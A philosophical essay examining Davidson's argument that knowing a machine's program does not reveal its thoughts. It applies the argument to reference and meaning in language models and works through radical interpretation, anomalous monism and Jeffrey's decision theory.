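A word's history alone may also not be enough to determine what it refers to. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, points out that every time people have used "water" in the presence of water, oxygen was present too, because water contains it. So the word's causal history leads back to both oxygen and water, and something else must explain why it refers only to water. Triangulation would not obviously help Davidson, since two people responding to water are also both in the presence of oxygen.

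Ostertag points out that Saul Kripke, whose work inspired this approach to names, required more than a causal link. Someone who learns a name must also intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. If you hear about Napoleon and give the name to your pet aardvark, you are not referring to the emperor, even though the name's history leads back to him. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very modest, since small children have it without being able to say what a speech community is. Whether a language model has even a modest intention of this kind is unsettled. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises a similar concern, that reference looks too thin if it is just a link from a model's output back through the training text to an object.

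### What training adds

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) makes a different argument, about the model's inner states. It takes two conditions from theories of how brain states represent things. The state must carry information about something, as smoke carries information about fire, and selection or learning must have given it the function of carrying that information. Cells in the visual part of the brain represent edges, for example, because evolution favoured cells that responded to edges. The second condition makes mistakes possible. A cell that fires when there is no edge is failing to perform its function, whereas smoke cannot make a mistake about fire because it has no such function.

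Text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it. On this account, a model's inner states get their function from training, most clearly from the later stage in which developers reward accurate answers. If an inner state survives that training because it helps the model get facts right, its function is to track those facts. This involves more than the inheritance of words that Mandelkern and Linzen describe, because training has shaped the model itself.

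Coelho Mollo and Millière consider whether pictures or a body would do better. They imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth. Engineers fit it to millions of people and train a network to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would connect the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick without ever having had any contact with a ball. Like a language model, it would have only other people's records, though much richer ones. In a 2026 blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that attaching a language model to a robot adds nothing by itself either. They are more interested in recent robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language and records of movement together. Training these models can therefore preserve inner states because they help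 the robot act successfully.

Davidson would agree that fitting a camera is not enough, since his dog-detecting computer had sensors. A robot that learned the word "dog" while meeting dogs in the company of people would come much closer to what he wanted. Davidson seems to disagree with Coelho Mollo and Millière about text-only training. But they say that a system can have inner states with content without having a mind or understanding anything. Davidson similarly accepted that a computer contains information about flights but denied that it has beliefs about them. Selection for successful behaviour is also fairly common. In a comment on the post, Wojciech Kryszak observed that engineers tune ordinary industrial controllers to guide behaviour successfully too, and asked what the difference was.

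### The sceptical answer

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that a model's sentences mean anything. Suppose that Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else assumes that she means a cricket bat. Most people would judge that she has said something false, so her intention must help to determine what she said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that all meaning depends on such intentions and that language models lack them. In their view, a model can't borrow meaning from a community either, because borrowing also requires an intention.

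Their reasons for denying models these attitudes are weaker than their case about Sita. They say that a model encodes "bat" the same way whatever the word means, but this is true only of the initial vector, before attention adjusts it to the preceding text. They also argue that the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so it has nothing to indicate that its numbers stand for language. But a nerve cell can't detect whether its input began at the eye or the ear, and people still mean things by their words.

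Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that Sita intends to say that a bat is in the window if her thought that it is there explains her saying so, even if the intention is not conscious or explicit. Whether anything in a language model plays a similar role depends partly on how the model works, which researchers can investigate.

If Davidson is right about cogs, an engineer can't tell from a model's weights alone what its word "dog" refers to. Two models could have exactly the same weights even though developers trained one on text by people who live among dogs and the other on identical text by people who live among cogs. If the models' words refer to anything, "dog" refers to dogs in the first model and cogs in the second.

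## Davidson's argument that a program does not reveal thought or rationality

The example of the two models with identical weights shows only that an engineer might not know what a word refers to. In "Representation and Interpretation", published in the same year as "Turing's Test", Davidson makes the much broader claim that someone who knows a machine's program and every detail of its hardware may still not know what the machine thinks or whether it thinks at all.

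A person is a physical object that works according to physical laws, so Davidson sees no reason in principle why people could not build an object that thinks, provided that it had learned from its dealings with the world. He asks his readers to suppose that a thinking digital computer exists and that they know its program. He argues that they still could not tell from the program what the computer is thinking.

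In one of Davidson's examples, which involves no program, builders copy a real person molecule by molecule. They may know everything about the copy's chemistry and nervous system and still have no idea what it thinks or feels. On Davidson's view, the copy would need time to acquire a history, as Swampman does, but the builders' records would be no more help a year later.

The builders could predict the copy's opinions by asking the person they copied about hers. If she distrusts dentists, the copy probably will too, once it has had time to form opinions. But the builders would have learned this by talking to her, since their records show only that she and the copy are physically alike. Davidson argues that the records don't reveal opinions because the builders describe the copy in one vocabulary and we describe thoughts in another, and no definitions or strict laws connect the two.

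### The argument in steps

Davidson does not number his premises, but they are roughly these:

1. A program specifies only form: which symbols go in, which come out, and the rules for getting from one to the other.
2. Form does not determine what symbols refer to or when they are true.
3. Nothing can have just one belief or desire. Each exists only within a large network of others.
4. To identify beliefs and desires, we have to use norms such as consistency and reasonableness.
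5. These norms have no role in the description of a program.
6. So knowing a device's program is not the same as knowing what the device thinks, and does not necessarily reveal whether it thinks.

The conclusion also applies to rationality. Davidson takes rationality to be coherence among attitudes, so we cannot judge how rational a device is without knowing which attitudes it has. Davidson considers the point about norms his most important reason for the conclusion.

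### Does a program leave out meaning?

Knowing a program is enough to explain why a device produces particular marks or sounds when it receives a given input. Davidson thinks programs are so easy to explain completely because they are restricted to form, and that this restriction also limits the explanation. Somebody who knew only the flight computer's rules would have no reason to say that it held information about flights, or about anything else, since the wine merchant could use the same rules.

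A program's designer usually intends some of its symbols to stand for things, but Davidson argues that a symbol that represents a flight for the designer does not automatically represent one for the device. Nobody assigned meanings to a language model's weights, but a researcher who finds that one of the model's inner states varies with the time of day still has to ask whether that state represents the time for the model or only for the researcher.

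Some philosophers deny that programs are purely formal. Michael Rescorla has argued that we identify some programs partly by what their symbols represent. Suppose a machine turns "1" and "1" into "10". It has added correctly if these are binary numerals, but not if they are decimal. On his view, whether the machine is running a program for addition depends on what the numerals stand for, so anyone who knows which program it is running already knows something about what its symbols mean.

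Davidson could reply that someone who had worked out the rules for handling the marks would not yet know which program, in Rescorla's richer sense, the machine was running. To find out, they would have to discover what the marks stand for, and perhaps for whom. So the premise still holds for the formal part of a program. But engineers seldom know only that part. They also have documentation, labels such as "departure time", and customers who can explain what they use the machine for.

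Davidson supports his claim that there is a gap between form and meaning with a theorem that the logician Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s, and says that Tarski has "clinched the matter". Roughly, a consistent language that can describe its own sentences and do some arithmetic cannot define a predicate that applies to all its true sentences and no others. If it could, it would contain a sentence L equivalent to "L is not true". But any adequate truth predicate makes "L is true" equivalent to L. So "L is true" would be equivalent to "L is not true", a contradiction.

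He has not, because a theorist need not speak the program's language. Lepore and Ludwig explain in *Davidson* that Tarski also showed how to define truth for one language in another. For every sentence of the first language, the definition yields a theorem such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". Davidson built his own theory of meaning on definitions like this. A theorist who knew the flight computer's program and how the airport worked could write such a definition for the computer's rows. One of its theorems would be that "AZ19 TUE 0830" is true if and only if Flight 19 leaves at 8:30 on Tuesdays.

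Form can sometimes separate truths from falsehoods. In 1929 the logician Mojżesz Presburger found a mechanical procedure that determines whether any sentence about the addition of whole numbers, written in a suitable formal language, is true or false. But one still has to know that the symbols are about whole numbers to recognise that the procedure is picking out truths.

Davidson could answer that the theorist needed the airport as well as the program. He could also point out that Tarski required the sentence on the right of each theorem to translate the sentence on the left, so the theorist must have some other way of finding out what the rows mean. These are good replies, but they don't depend on Tarski's theorem, since the wine merchant's stock list illustrates the same point without any logic. Davidson had been more cautious in 1970, when he used truth as an analogy for mental concepts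 and warned that the analogy "should not be strained".

So a program does not by itself settle what its symbols mean. But a theorist who also knew the machine's surroundings and history would have little trouble getting from the symbols' form to their meaning. To show that this theorist would still lack something, Davidson needs his premises about attitudes.

### One belief needs many others

Davidson thinks we are speaking metaphorically when we say that a computer plays chess. To play chess, one must want to win, or at least understand what winning is. This requires a general idea of winning, as well as the ideas of a rule and of an activity that people pursue for its own sake. A player must also move the pieces intentionally, which requires a desire and a belief that the move may help to satisfy it. Ordinary desires compete with one another and weaken after repeated disappointment. A machine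 that only produces chess moves has none of these ideas, beliefs or desires.

Davidson likewise denies that the flight computer knows when Flight 19 leaves, because it has no information about what flights are or where to find Turin, and nothing in it even identifies Tuesday as a day. He grants that a programmer could easily add this information, and in principle anything else that was missing. The need for a large network is therefore no reason to think that computers cannot have beliefs.

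An example in Davidson's "Mental Events" (1970) might be a reason to think that we cannot infer beliefs from a physical or formal description. Davidson imagines trying to define, without any mental terms, what it is for a man to believe that there is life on Mars. We could begin by saying that he makes the sound "Yes" when he hears the sound "Is there life on Mars?" But this shows what he believes only if he understands English, noticed the question and meant to answer it. Each time we repair the definition, we seem to need another mental term.

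The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* points out that this is only a hint, since it doesn't explain why nobody could finish the repairs. Physical concepts depend on one another too. Davidson's example is length. If one stick could be longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, we could not assign a length to any of them. So even a single measurement relies on a whole theory of rigid objects, but nobody concludes that physics leaves out length. Davidson agreed that interdependence was not enough to separate the mental from the physical.

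His premise also implies that reading a program could show that a machine lacks beliefs, even if it could never show that a machine has them. Anyone who reads the flight computer's code can see that "TUE" is connected with nothing except the beginnings of certain rows. If a belief about Tuesday requires many other beliefs, this is a good reason to deny that the machine has one.

### Norms that identify a belief

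A woman who believes that Tahiti is east of Honolulu should also believe that Honolulu is west of Tahiti. This is a norm in the familiar sense, a standard we can use to criticise her. Davidson thinks we also use it to find out what she believes. If we are certain that she believes Honolulu is west of Tahiti, and she then seems to tell us that Tahiti is west of Honolulu, we have probably misunderstood her. His reason is that a belief is the belief it is largely because of its logical relations to other beliefs, not that people happen to contradict themselves rarely. If we change those relations, we change which belief it is, and if we change too many, there is no belief left.

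*The Normativity of Intentionality* finds two principles behind this view: having a mind means having a mostly coherent network of states, and the content of each state depends on the inferences that connect it with the others. Neither principle requires perfect rationality. Lepore and Ludwig explain in *Donald Davidson* (2004) that Davidson thought people could be irrational, but only if their thought was largely rational. For example, to call somebody weak-willed, we have to credit them with reasoning well enough to see that they should be doing something else.

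Scientists use norms in every subject, since they all prefer simple theories that fit the evidence. An observer who studies thought must also find the thinker largely reasonable by the observer's own standards, a requirement that physicists don't face when they study quarks. The next section explains how an interpreter meets this requirement. A program specifies what the device will do next, but not whether doing it would be reasonable.

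Davidson supported his view with an experiment he describes in "Psychology as Philosophy". He and Merrill Carlsmith repeatedly offered people the same choices, in a form complicated enough to stop them noticing the repetition. Some people's choices were circular, in that they preferred a to b, b to c, and c to a. After six sessions these circles had almost disappeared, although nobody had received any reward or feedback. When Davidson combined all the sessions and took each person's more frequent choice as the real preference, he found almost no circles. He concluded that we can easily interpret choices as forming a consistent pattern, and that we are committed to finding a good deal of consistency if we speak of preferences at all.

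One could draw nearly the opposite lesson from the fact that the participants became more consistent with practice. Since this was a discovery about them and might have turned out otherwise, it suggests that coherence is at least partly a matter of how people's states affect one another.

Functionalists go further in this direction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), they hold that a state is a particular type of mental state because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. A belief that it is raining might be a state that rain tends to cause and that, together with a desire to stay dry, tends to make its owner pick up an umbrella. Similarly, people who believe p, and believe that p implies q, tend to come to believe q. These statements describe causes and effects, not what anyone ought to think or do. A program can specify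 a device whose states have such effects on one another, so on this view, it seems we could learn from the program that the device has beliefs.

Davidson could ask how we recognise an inference. In a drinks machine, a coin produces one state and a button produces another, and together these cause a third state, which releases a can. We would not say that the machine had drawn a conclusion. To recognise a causal sequence as reasoning, we have to see that the last state follows logically from the earlier ones, which requires treating the states as having contents and judging them by the standards of logic.

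Even so, people who read programs also know some logic. An engineer who knows arithmetic can see from a calculator's circuit diagram that it adds correctly, even though the word "correctly" isn't on the diagram. Likewise, someone might apply the norms of reasoning to a program whose description contains none. Davidson's premise that these norms have no role in describing a program is plausible, but it doesn't show that a reader who has both the program and the norms couldn't find the thoughts.

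John McDowell defends Davidson by pointing to norms that are harder to write down than the rules of deduction, such as that we ought to act on all the considerations available to us and believe whatever our total evidence supports. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, we may never fully understand what such norms require, so nobody could state them completely. The entry replies that McDowell is talking about what people *ought* to think, whereas a science of the mind would need to describe what they *do* think. People are only roughly rational, so one might describe their thinking accurately without a full account of ideal rationality.

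Papineau (1999) doubts that norms of judgement present any special difficulty, arguing that they derive from moral or personal values, particularly the value people attach to truth. If the woman ought to correct her geography because she cares about getting things right, that "ought" might not help to make her state a belief. Davidson would answer that a creature whose states were too incoherent would have no beliefs to correct, whether or not it valued truth. They disagree about whether the norms or the beliefs come first, and the example of Tahiti does not settle this, because it shows only how we decide what somebody believes.

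Jackman makes a more damaging objection in *Belief, Rationality, and Psychophysical Laws*. He argues that the ideal of rationality supposed to be essential to belief can be understood in radically different ways, and that Davidson's argument is plausible only as long as we fail to distinguish two of them. If the ideal is a fair amount of consistency, people do meet it, but a causal description might capture it too. If the ideal is perfect rationality, a causal description of real people will never capture it, but nobody has to be perfectly rational to have beliefs. Davidson needs a single standard that ordinary believers can meet and that no non-mental description can capture.

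### Solubility and sunburn

Scientists often begin with a concept like solubility and later find the mechanism behind it. To call sugar soluble is to say that something about it makes it dissolve in water, even if we don't know what. Once chemists know how water pulls apart the molecules in a sugar crystal, they can explain why sugar dissolves without mentioning solubility. Beliefs are dispositions, like solubility, since they cause people to act in certain ways when they also have certain desires. So one might hope that a machine's program, or a theory of the brain, would replace our talk of belief in the same way.

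Davidson thinks this hope is mistaken, because we identify a belief not only by its effects but also by its logical relations to other beliefs and by the things in the world that it is about. Columbus could have been wrong that the world was round, but he could not have believed it if there had been no world. A description of a mechanism does not preserve these relations. Davidson says that a description of a person's thoughts and a description of the mechanism cannot match exactly, even if we know everything about the mechanism.

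Davidson compares beliefs with sunburn. Two patches of skin could be exactly alike, but only one of them sunburnt, because the sun caused one burn and a lamp caused the other. So nobody could define sunburn by the condition of the skin alone.

But a doctor can still diagnose sunburn by looking at the skin. Most burns that look like sunburn come from the sun, so the skin's appearance is excellent evidence of sunburn, though not proof. If beliefs are like sunburn in this respect, a machine's inner states might be excellent evidence of what it believes, even though Davidson's comparison shows that a description of the mechanism could not replace the concept of belief.

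The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that Davidson often claims that concepts defined by causes and effects cannot appear in exceptionless laws, but never really argues for this or explains how it is connected with his claims about norms.

Some scientists might prefer to give up the concept of belief and describe people as processing devices, leaving out what their inner states are about. Davidson agrees that a really precise science would probably do this. But he thinks such a science would not explain thought and action, because it would have a different subject.

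### Why there are no strict laws linking mind and body

Behind the 1990 essay lies a theory that Davidson had set out twenty years earlier in "Mental Events". He starts from three principles that seem to conflict:

- Some mental events cause physical events, or are caused by them.
- Whenever one event causes another, some strict law covers the two events.
- No strict laws connect events described as mental with events described as physical.

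A strict law has no exceptions and no qualifications such as "other things being equal". Davidson reconciles the principles by separating events from descriptions of them. One event causes another however we describe them, but a law applies to events only under certain descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example of ice that makes a car skid. There is no strict law about icy roads and skids, but if Davidson is right, some strict law in the vocabulary of physics covers what happened.

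If a decision causes an arm to move, some strict law must cover the two events, and it cannot be a law about decisions. Davidson thinks that only physics can supply such laws, so the decision must also have a physical description, which makes it a physical event. He calls this view anomalous monism. It is monism because every mental event is a physical event, and anomalous because no strict laws govern mental events under their mental descriptions.

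In "Representation and Interpretation", Davidson uses an analogy to explain how this could be so. He imagines counting sheep to fall asleep, with an occasional goat among them. He is so drowsy that he has forgotten the words "sheep" and "goat", but he can still number the animals. He can therefore list every sheep he has counted so far (animals 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 12) and every goat (animals 3, 9, 10 and 11). But he cannot use the numbers to work out what to expect of animal 13, or to state a generalisation such as "goats have horns". Similarly, we might be able to describe each of a person's past decisions in physical terms without having any physical description that fits decisions in general.

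The analogy explains Davidson's claim better than it supports it. The counter has difficulty because the numbers have nothing to do with what the animals are like. If he opened his eyes, he would soon notice the horns on animals 3, 9, 10 and 11. Physical descriptions of brains and machines are much more informative than numbers in a queue.

Davidson also rejects some popular arguments for his own conclusion. One is that no physical description could cover all greetings, because people can greet one another by bowing, winking, whistling and so on. He calls this argument fatuous, since there are also endless ways for something to acquire a positive charge, which is a physical event. Another is that the same gesture can mean yes in Austria and no in Greece. He replies that Austria and Greece are physically different places, so a physical description could include more of the surroundings. He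 thinks the norms separate the mental from the physical, rather than complexity or context.

Jaegwon Kim tried in 1985 to turn the point about norms into a more rigorous argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs. It runs roughly like this:

1. Anyone who believes p, and believes that p implies q, must also believe q. The connection is necessary, because we would not credit a person with the first two beliefs without the third.
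2. Suppose that strict laws paired each of these beliefs with a physical state.
3. A physical law connecting those states would then explain why the beliefs go together.
4. But physical laws could have been different, so the connection between the beliefs could have been different too.
5. This contradicts the first step, so there are no such pairings.

The entry objects that Kim's argument needs an exceptionless principle about what people believe, and Davidson denied that any exist. The third step is also doubtful. A calculator's wiring explains why it displays 4 when someone enters 2 + 2. The wiring could have been different, but it doesn't follow that 2 + 2 could have equaled something else. Similarly, a physical law might explain how a person comes to believe q without explaining why q follows from p.

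Even if Davidson is right that there are no strict laws, much looser ones could still be useful. He says himself that if one kind of mental event has usually accompanied a certain kind of physical event, we often have good reason to expect it to do so again. He mentions how much people know about how chemical substances affect alertness and mood, and he expects brain research to explain more and more about why we think as we do. Geologists also work without strict laws of their own, and they still learn about the past from rocks.

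### Art, the artificial man

Davidson had considered the case of complete knowledge in "The Material Mind" (1973). He imagines that scientists understand the brain perfectly and have built an artificial man, Art, from a few dollars' worth of water and other common materials. Art is physically indistinguishable from a human being, inside and out, and his makers can explain his every movement in terms of physics. If someone sticks a pin in him, he jumps away and makes a sound like "Ouch!"

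Art's makers still have to interpret him. They might discover exactly which sights and sounds lead him to say "That's a whale". But whether he would still say it after learning that the animal was not a mammal depends on what he means by "mammal", which depends in turn on other words and beliefs. To find out, the makers would have to make sense of the whole pattern of what he says and does, as they would with anybody else. They could not do it by examining one part of his brain.

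Davidson accepts, however, that knowing how Art works can defeat the evidence from his behaviour that he thinks. If we found a radio receiver in him, and learned that another person was sending signals to make him move, we would no longer be tempted to credit him with thoughts. Davidson adds that any important difference under the skin might make us hesitate. He denies only that knowing how Art works could, by itself, force us to conclude that he is angry or believes that Beethoven died in Vienna.

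Davidson also describes as an "unimportant shortcut" the possibility that Art's makers could take him apart and work out what he would do in any fully specified situation, instead of experimenting to see how he behaves. But this would be a great advantage to an interpreter. We see only a tiny part of what a human being would say and do in different circumstances, and we can never repeat a conversation from exactly the same starting point. Someone with a machine's complete program could repeat one as often as they liked. Davidson is right that they would then have to interpret the results, but they would have as much evidence of behaviour as any interpreter could want. Complete knowledge of a program might therefore lead to knowledge of the machine's thoughts, through the behaviour it lets us predict.

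### If the physical facts fix the mental facts

Davidson holds that two events cannot differ mentally without differing physically, a relation philosophers call supervenience. Kim and other critics have argued that this implies the laws Davidson rejects. If Art's complete physical condition guarantees that he is angry, then anything in the same condition, with the same surroundings and history, must be angry too. That looks very much like a law connecting the physical with the mental. Someone who knew all the physical facts and all such laws could work out what everybody was thinking.

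Davidson replied that one kind of fact can depend on another without being definable in terms of it. He thought the relation between truth and syntax was an example. Two sentences of a formal language with the same form cannot differ in truth, but Tarski proved that a rich enough language has no predicate of its own syntax that picks out all its truths. Davidson could also ask how anyone would learn the laws that Kim describes. People would first have to find out, by ordinary interpretation, what somebody in a given physical condition was thinking. A complete physical condition, with its surroundings and history, is so specific that it might never recur.

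These replies work well for programs. A program is only a small part of the physical facts, and it leaves out the history that Davidson considers essential to thought. Two devices could run the same program and differ in what they think, or perhaps in whether they think, without violating supervenience. The replies are less convincing for someone who knows every physical fact, including every sound and movement that a person has ever made or will make. Davidson says we cannot assume that someone with this knowledge could explain even one mental event, described as mental. But if they also had our ordinary concepts of belief and desire, they would have everything we use to understand each other, though they would still have to interpret.

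### How much the argument proves

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart was sympathetic to Davidson's case against reducing psychology to physics, but suspected that the opponents it was aimed at would find it circular. Davidson says that if we allowed strict laws between the mental and the physical, we would no longer be talking about belief and desire as we normally understand them. His opponents think that science might discover such laws about belief and desire as we normally understand them. His charge that they have changed the subject will persuade them only if they already accept his view of what belief and desire are.

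Davidson accepted Smart's judgement, and later said he was even more convinced of it. Smart had added that there are no knock-down arguments in philosophy, and that at some point we have to fall back on what seems more plausible. Davidson had also said in "Mental Events" that nothing he could offer for the irreducibility of the mental deserved to be called a proof.

Davidson concludes only that understanding a program will "not, then, necessarily" reveal thought. He can show this without proving irreducibility, because a program leaves out what its symbols stand for and how the device came to use them. The objections to his more ambitious premises do not affect this argument.

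At the end of the essay, Davidson makes the stronger claim that the *only* way to tell whether a device has beliefs and desires is to try to interpret its behaviour as we interpret a person's. This does not follow from his more modest conclusion that a program guarantees nothing about thought. There could still be evidence of thought other than behaviour, just as a doctor can recognise sunburn without having watched the patient lie in the sun. To justify the stronger claim, Davidson has to show that there is nothing more to having beliefs and desires than what a fully informed interpreter could find.

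## How an interpreter finds beliefs and rationality

Davidson thinks we would find out what a machine believes the same way we would find out what a stranger believes if nobody had ever translated the stranger's language. He calls this radical interpretation. The interpreter starts without knowing any of the speaker's beliefs, desires or meanings, and tries to work out all three from what the speaker does and what is happening at the time. An interpreter who succeeds learns what the speaker thinks and how well those thoughts fit together, which is what Davidson means by rationality.

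The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that nobody learns a language this way, and that field linguists use far more information. In *Could There Be a Science of Rationality?*, Davidson replies that he never meant to describe what linguists or children do. He wants to show that a little evidence of the right kind would be enough in principle, because that would reveal something about what beliefs, desires and meanings are.

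### Three unknowns

A man who bets on a horse may think it is likely to win, or he may think it is unlikely to win but like the odds. We see only the bet, which depends on both how strongly he believes the horse will win and how much he wants the winnings. In the 1920s the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way to separate belief from desire. Suppose a woman can choose between two gambles on a coin. In the first she gets a horse if it lands heads and a cow if it lands tails, and in the second it is the other way round. If she would rather have the horse but does not care which gamble she gets, she must think heads and tails equally likely. Ramsey showed that, with one such even chance, an interpreter can use further wagers to measure how much she values everything else, and then how strongly she believes everything else.

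Meaning and belief are similarly hard to separate. A man who says "Es regnet" whenever the garden sprinkler wets his window may mean that it is raining and be mistaken, or he may mean that the sprinkler is on and be right. Ramsey's method does not separate the two, because the experimenter has to explain the gambles and the woman has to understand the explanation. When psychologists test people's choices, their subjects are also really choosing between sentences, and Davidson points out that the experimenters assume they know what these sentences mean to the subjects.

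So he looks for evidence that an interpreter could have before translating anything. He chooses a person's preference for one sentence being true rather than another, which an interpreter might discover without knowing what either sentence means.

This evidence goes slightly beyond bare behaviour, since preferring that a sentence be true is already an attitude. Davidson acknowledges that he is not reducing the mental to something else. It is safe to assume that a person has preferences, because nobody doubts that people prefer some things to others. The assumption matters much more with a machine, because when a computer displays "A" and not "B", we can't simply record that it prefers A. We have to treat its outputs as preferences provisionally and see whether the rest of the interpretation works.

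### Getting a probability out of preferences

To avoid gambles, Davidson borrows a version of decision theory from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Write P(A) for how likely someone thinks a sentence A is to be true, and d(A) for its desirability, meaning how much she would like it to be true, considering everything that would probably be true along with it. If A and B cannot both be true, and she gives at least one of them some chance, Jeffrey's rule is:

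d(A or B) = (P(A) × d(A) + P(B) × d(B)) / (P(A) + P(B))

The desirability of "A or B" is therefore an average of the desirabilities of A and B, in which the more likely sentence counts for more. Suppose a woman's raffle ticket has a 10 per cent chance of winning a horse, which she values at 10, and a 30 per cent chance of winning a cow, which she values at 2. Then the desirability of "I win the horse or the cow" is (0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 2) / 0.4, which is 4.

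Now let B be the negation of A. The two sentences cannot both be true, and their probabilities add up to 1, so the rule becomes:

d(A or not-A) = P(A) × d(A) + (1 − P(A)) × d(not-A)

"A or not-A" is a tautology, a sentence that is true whatever happens. Nobody has any reason to be glad or sorry that it is true, so Jeffrey gives it a desirability of 0. Rearranging the equation gives:

P(A) = d(not-A) / (d(not-A) − d(A))

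Suppose a woman has applied for a job. "I got the job" has a desirability of 3 for her, and "I did not get the job" has a desirability of −1. Then P(A) = −1 / (−1 − 3) = 0.25, so she thinks she has one chance in four. We can infer this because bad news disappoints us less when we expected it. If failure had a desirability of only −0.03, she would think her chance was about 1 per cent.

Preferences by themselves only put sentences in order, so the interpreter still needs a way to get the numbers 3 and −1. Jeffrey proved that a rich enough pattern of preferences yields such numbers, but they are not unique. In the job applicant's case, we can multiply the probability of every sentence X by 1 + d(X)/3, where d(X) is its desirability, and divide d(X) by the same amount. "I got the job" and its negation then each have a probability of 0.5, with desirabilities of 1.5 and −1.5. As long as every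 sentence's original desirability is above −3, her order of preference stays the same and Jeffrey's rule still holds. So the same preferences fit someone who gives herself one chance in four of getting the job and someone who gives herself an even chance.

Davidson considers this looseness appropriate. He says there is similar looseness in interpreting words, where we can change what we take a speaker to mean if we also change what we take her to believe, and he finds it no more troublesome than being able to weigh things in grams or ounces. The comparison with units understates the problem, because a parcel weighs the same in either unit, whereas one chance in four and an even chance look like different opinions. However, some comparisons between the woman's beliefs hold whichever set of numbers the interpreter uses. If two pieces of good news would be equally welcome, and she would mind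 more if the first turned out to be false, then she thinks the first is more likely.

### From "not" to coffee

Jeffrey's method requires the interpreter to know which of the speaker's sentences are negations of which others. Davidson proposes a way to find this out. Suppose the speaker has a word "blick" that joins two sentences, as "and" does, and that the truth of the whole depends only on the truth of the two parts. The interpreter guesses that "s blick t" means "not both s and t". If so, "s blick s" means "not s", and the interpreter can build a tautology with "blick" as its only connecting word. Jeffrey's rule then implies that the speaker never ranks s and "s blick s" both above this tautology or both below it. Davidson argues that if this pattern holds for all her sentences, and she is not indifferent among the negations, "blick" can only mean "not both". Logicians can define "and",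 "or" and "if" in terms of "not both", so the interpreter can now recognise those as well.

Once these words are identified, the interpreter can calculate how likely the speaker thinks each of her sentences is to be true, without yet having translated a complete sentence. The interpreter then watches how these probabilities change with events they can both observe. If the speaker becomes confident of a sentence whenever the coffee is ready, and loses confidence in it when the coffee isn't, the sentence probably means that the coffee is ready. The interpreter can translate more theoretical words only after learning what the speaker counts as evidence for what. For example, a sentence that becomes much more probable to her when litmus paper turns red may well be about acid.

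### When the pattern breaks

Preferences can fail to fit this scheme. Suppose the job applicant seems to prefer both "I got the job" and "I did not get the job" to a tautology, with desirabilities of 3 and 1. The formula gives P(A) = 1 / (1 − 3) = −0.5, which is not a probability, because no weighted average of two positive numbers can be 0. Circular preferences, like those in Davidson's experiment with Carlsmith, also fail, because no set of numbers can fit them.

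An interpreter who came across the first pattern would consider other explanations before calling the woman irrational. She may be tired of waiting and want to hear today, whatever the result. In that case she prefers "I will hear today" to a tautology, and the interpreter mistook this for a preference about the result. She may also have changed her mind between the two questions, or the word that the interpreter took for "not" may mean something else. It is reasonable to say that her preferences conflict only if these explanations fail.

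Each explanation relies on what the interpreter has already worked out. To say that this woman has conflicting preferences about a job, the interpreter must have identified "not" and "job" in her language, which was possible only because most of her preferences fit together. If her preferences conflicted everywhere, no word would behave like "not". The interpreter then couldn't work out any probabilities, and so couldn't connect her sentences with coffee or acid. There would be sounds and movements but no beliefs to describe as inconsistent. This is why Davidson thinks irrationality is possible only in a creature that is mostly rational.

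### Charity, and whose standards it uses

Real speakers are never as orderly as Jeffrey's rule requires. Davidson admits that his formal theory assumes perfect logic, has no place for irrationality and does not describe how people revise their opinions when they learn something. To apply it to anyone, the interpreter needs what he calls the principle of charity. Lepore and Ludwig explain that he later divided this into two principles. The principle of coherence requires the interpreter to find the speaker's attitudes largely consistent and sensibly related to her actions. The principle of correspondence requires the interpreter to assume that she is responding to the same features of the world as the interpreter would in her position and with her history. If she is looking through a window wet from sprinklers, for example, it may be more charitable to suppose that she wrongly thinks it is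 raining than that the word she uses means sprinklers.

Davidson gives rough advice on where to expect agreement. Agreement usually matters more on general regularities than on single cases, and more on what anyone can see than on what is hidden or badly observed. He doubts that such rules could ever be precise.

An interpreter who assumes that a speaker is rational can still discover whether the speaker is, because the assumption can fail. The interpreter looks for a way of assigning beliefs, desires and meanings that makes the speaker mostly coherent and mostly right, and such an assignment may not exist. Probably no assignment would turn the noises of a waterfall into a language in which "not" works as negation and one sentence tends to occur when there is hot coffee.

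A deeper worry is that interpreters have to rely on their own standards of reasoning. Davidson acknowledges that we cannot check our norms against other people's the way we check one thermometer against another, because we need our own norms to understand those people. So if a machine reasoned well by standards very different from ours, an interpreter might not recognize its reasoning at all. Davidson would say that a machine whose standards differed enough from ours would have no thoughts. This requires him to assume that being interpretable is part of what it is to have thoughts, which Lepore and Ludwig identify as a fundamental assumption of his work. Ludwig reports that he and Lepore accept only a weaker claim, that for every speaker there is some other speaker who could interpret them correctly in some environment. They think this claim is too weak to support most of what Davidson wanted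 to say about language and thought.

### Is behaviour the only evidence?

Ludwig takes Davidson's interpreter to rely ultimately on behavioural evidence alone, with preferences and beliefs about sentences as an intermediate stage. Davidson's own remarks are less strict. He denies that there is any limit, in advance, on what evidence may be relevant to language, and he says it would be "vastly interesting" to know more about the mechanisms behind our linguistic abilities. He argues that what people mean must depend at least partly on what others can pick up from watching them, since everyone has to learn a first language from people who already speak it.

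This is hard to reconcile with his statement in "Representation and Interpretation" that the only way to tell whether a device has beliefs is to interpret its behaviour. Perhaps he thought that facts about the mechanism could help to explain an ability to think but could never show that a device has it. He assumes elsewhere that, given enough time and the right surroundings, we can tell whether an object thinks "without any clear idea of what is inside the skin".

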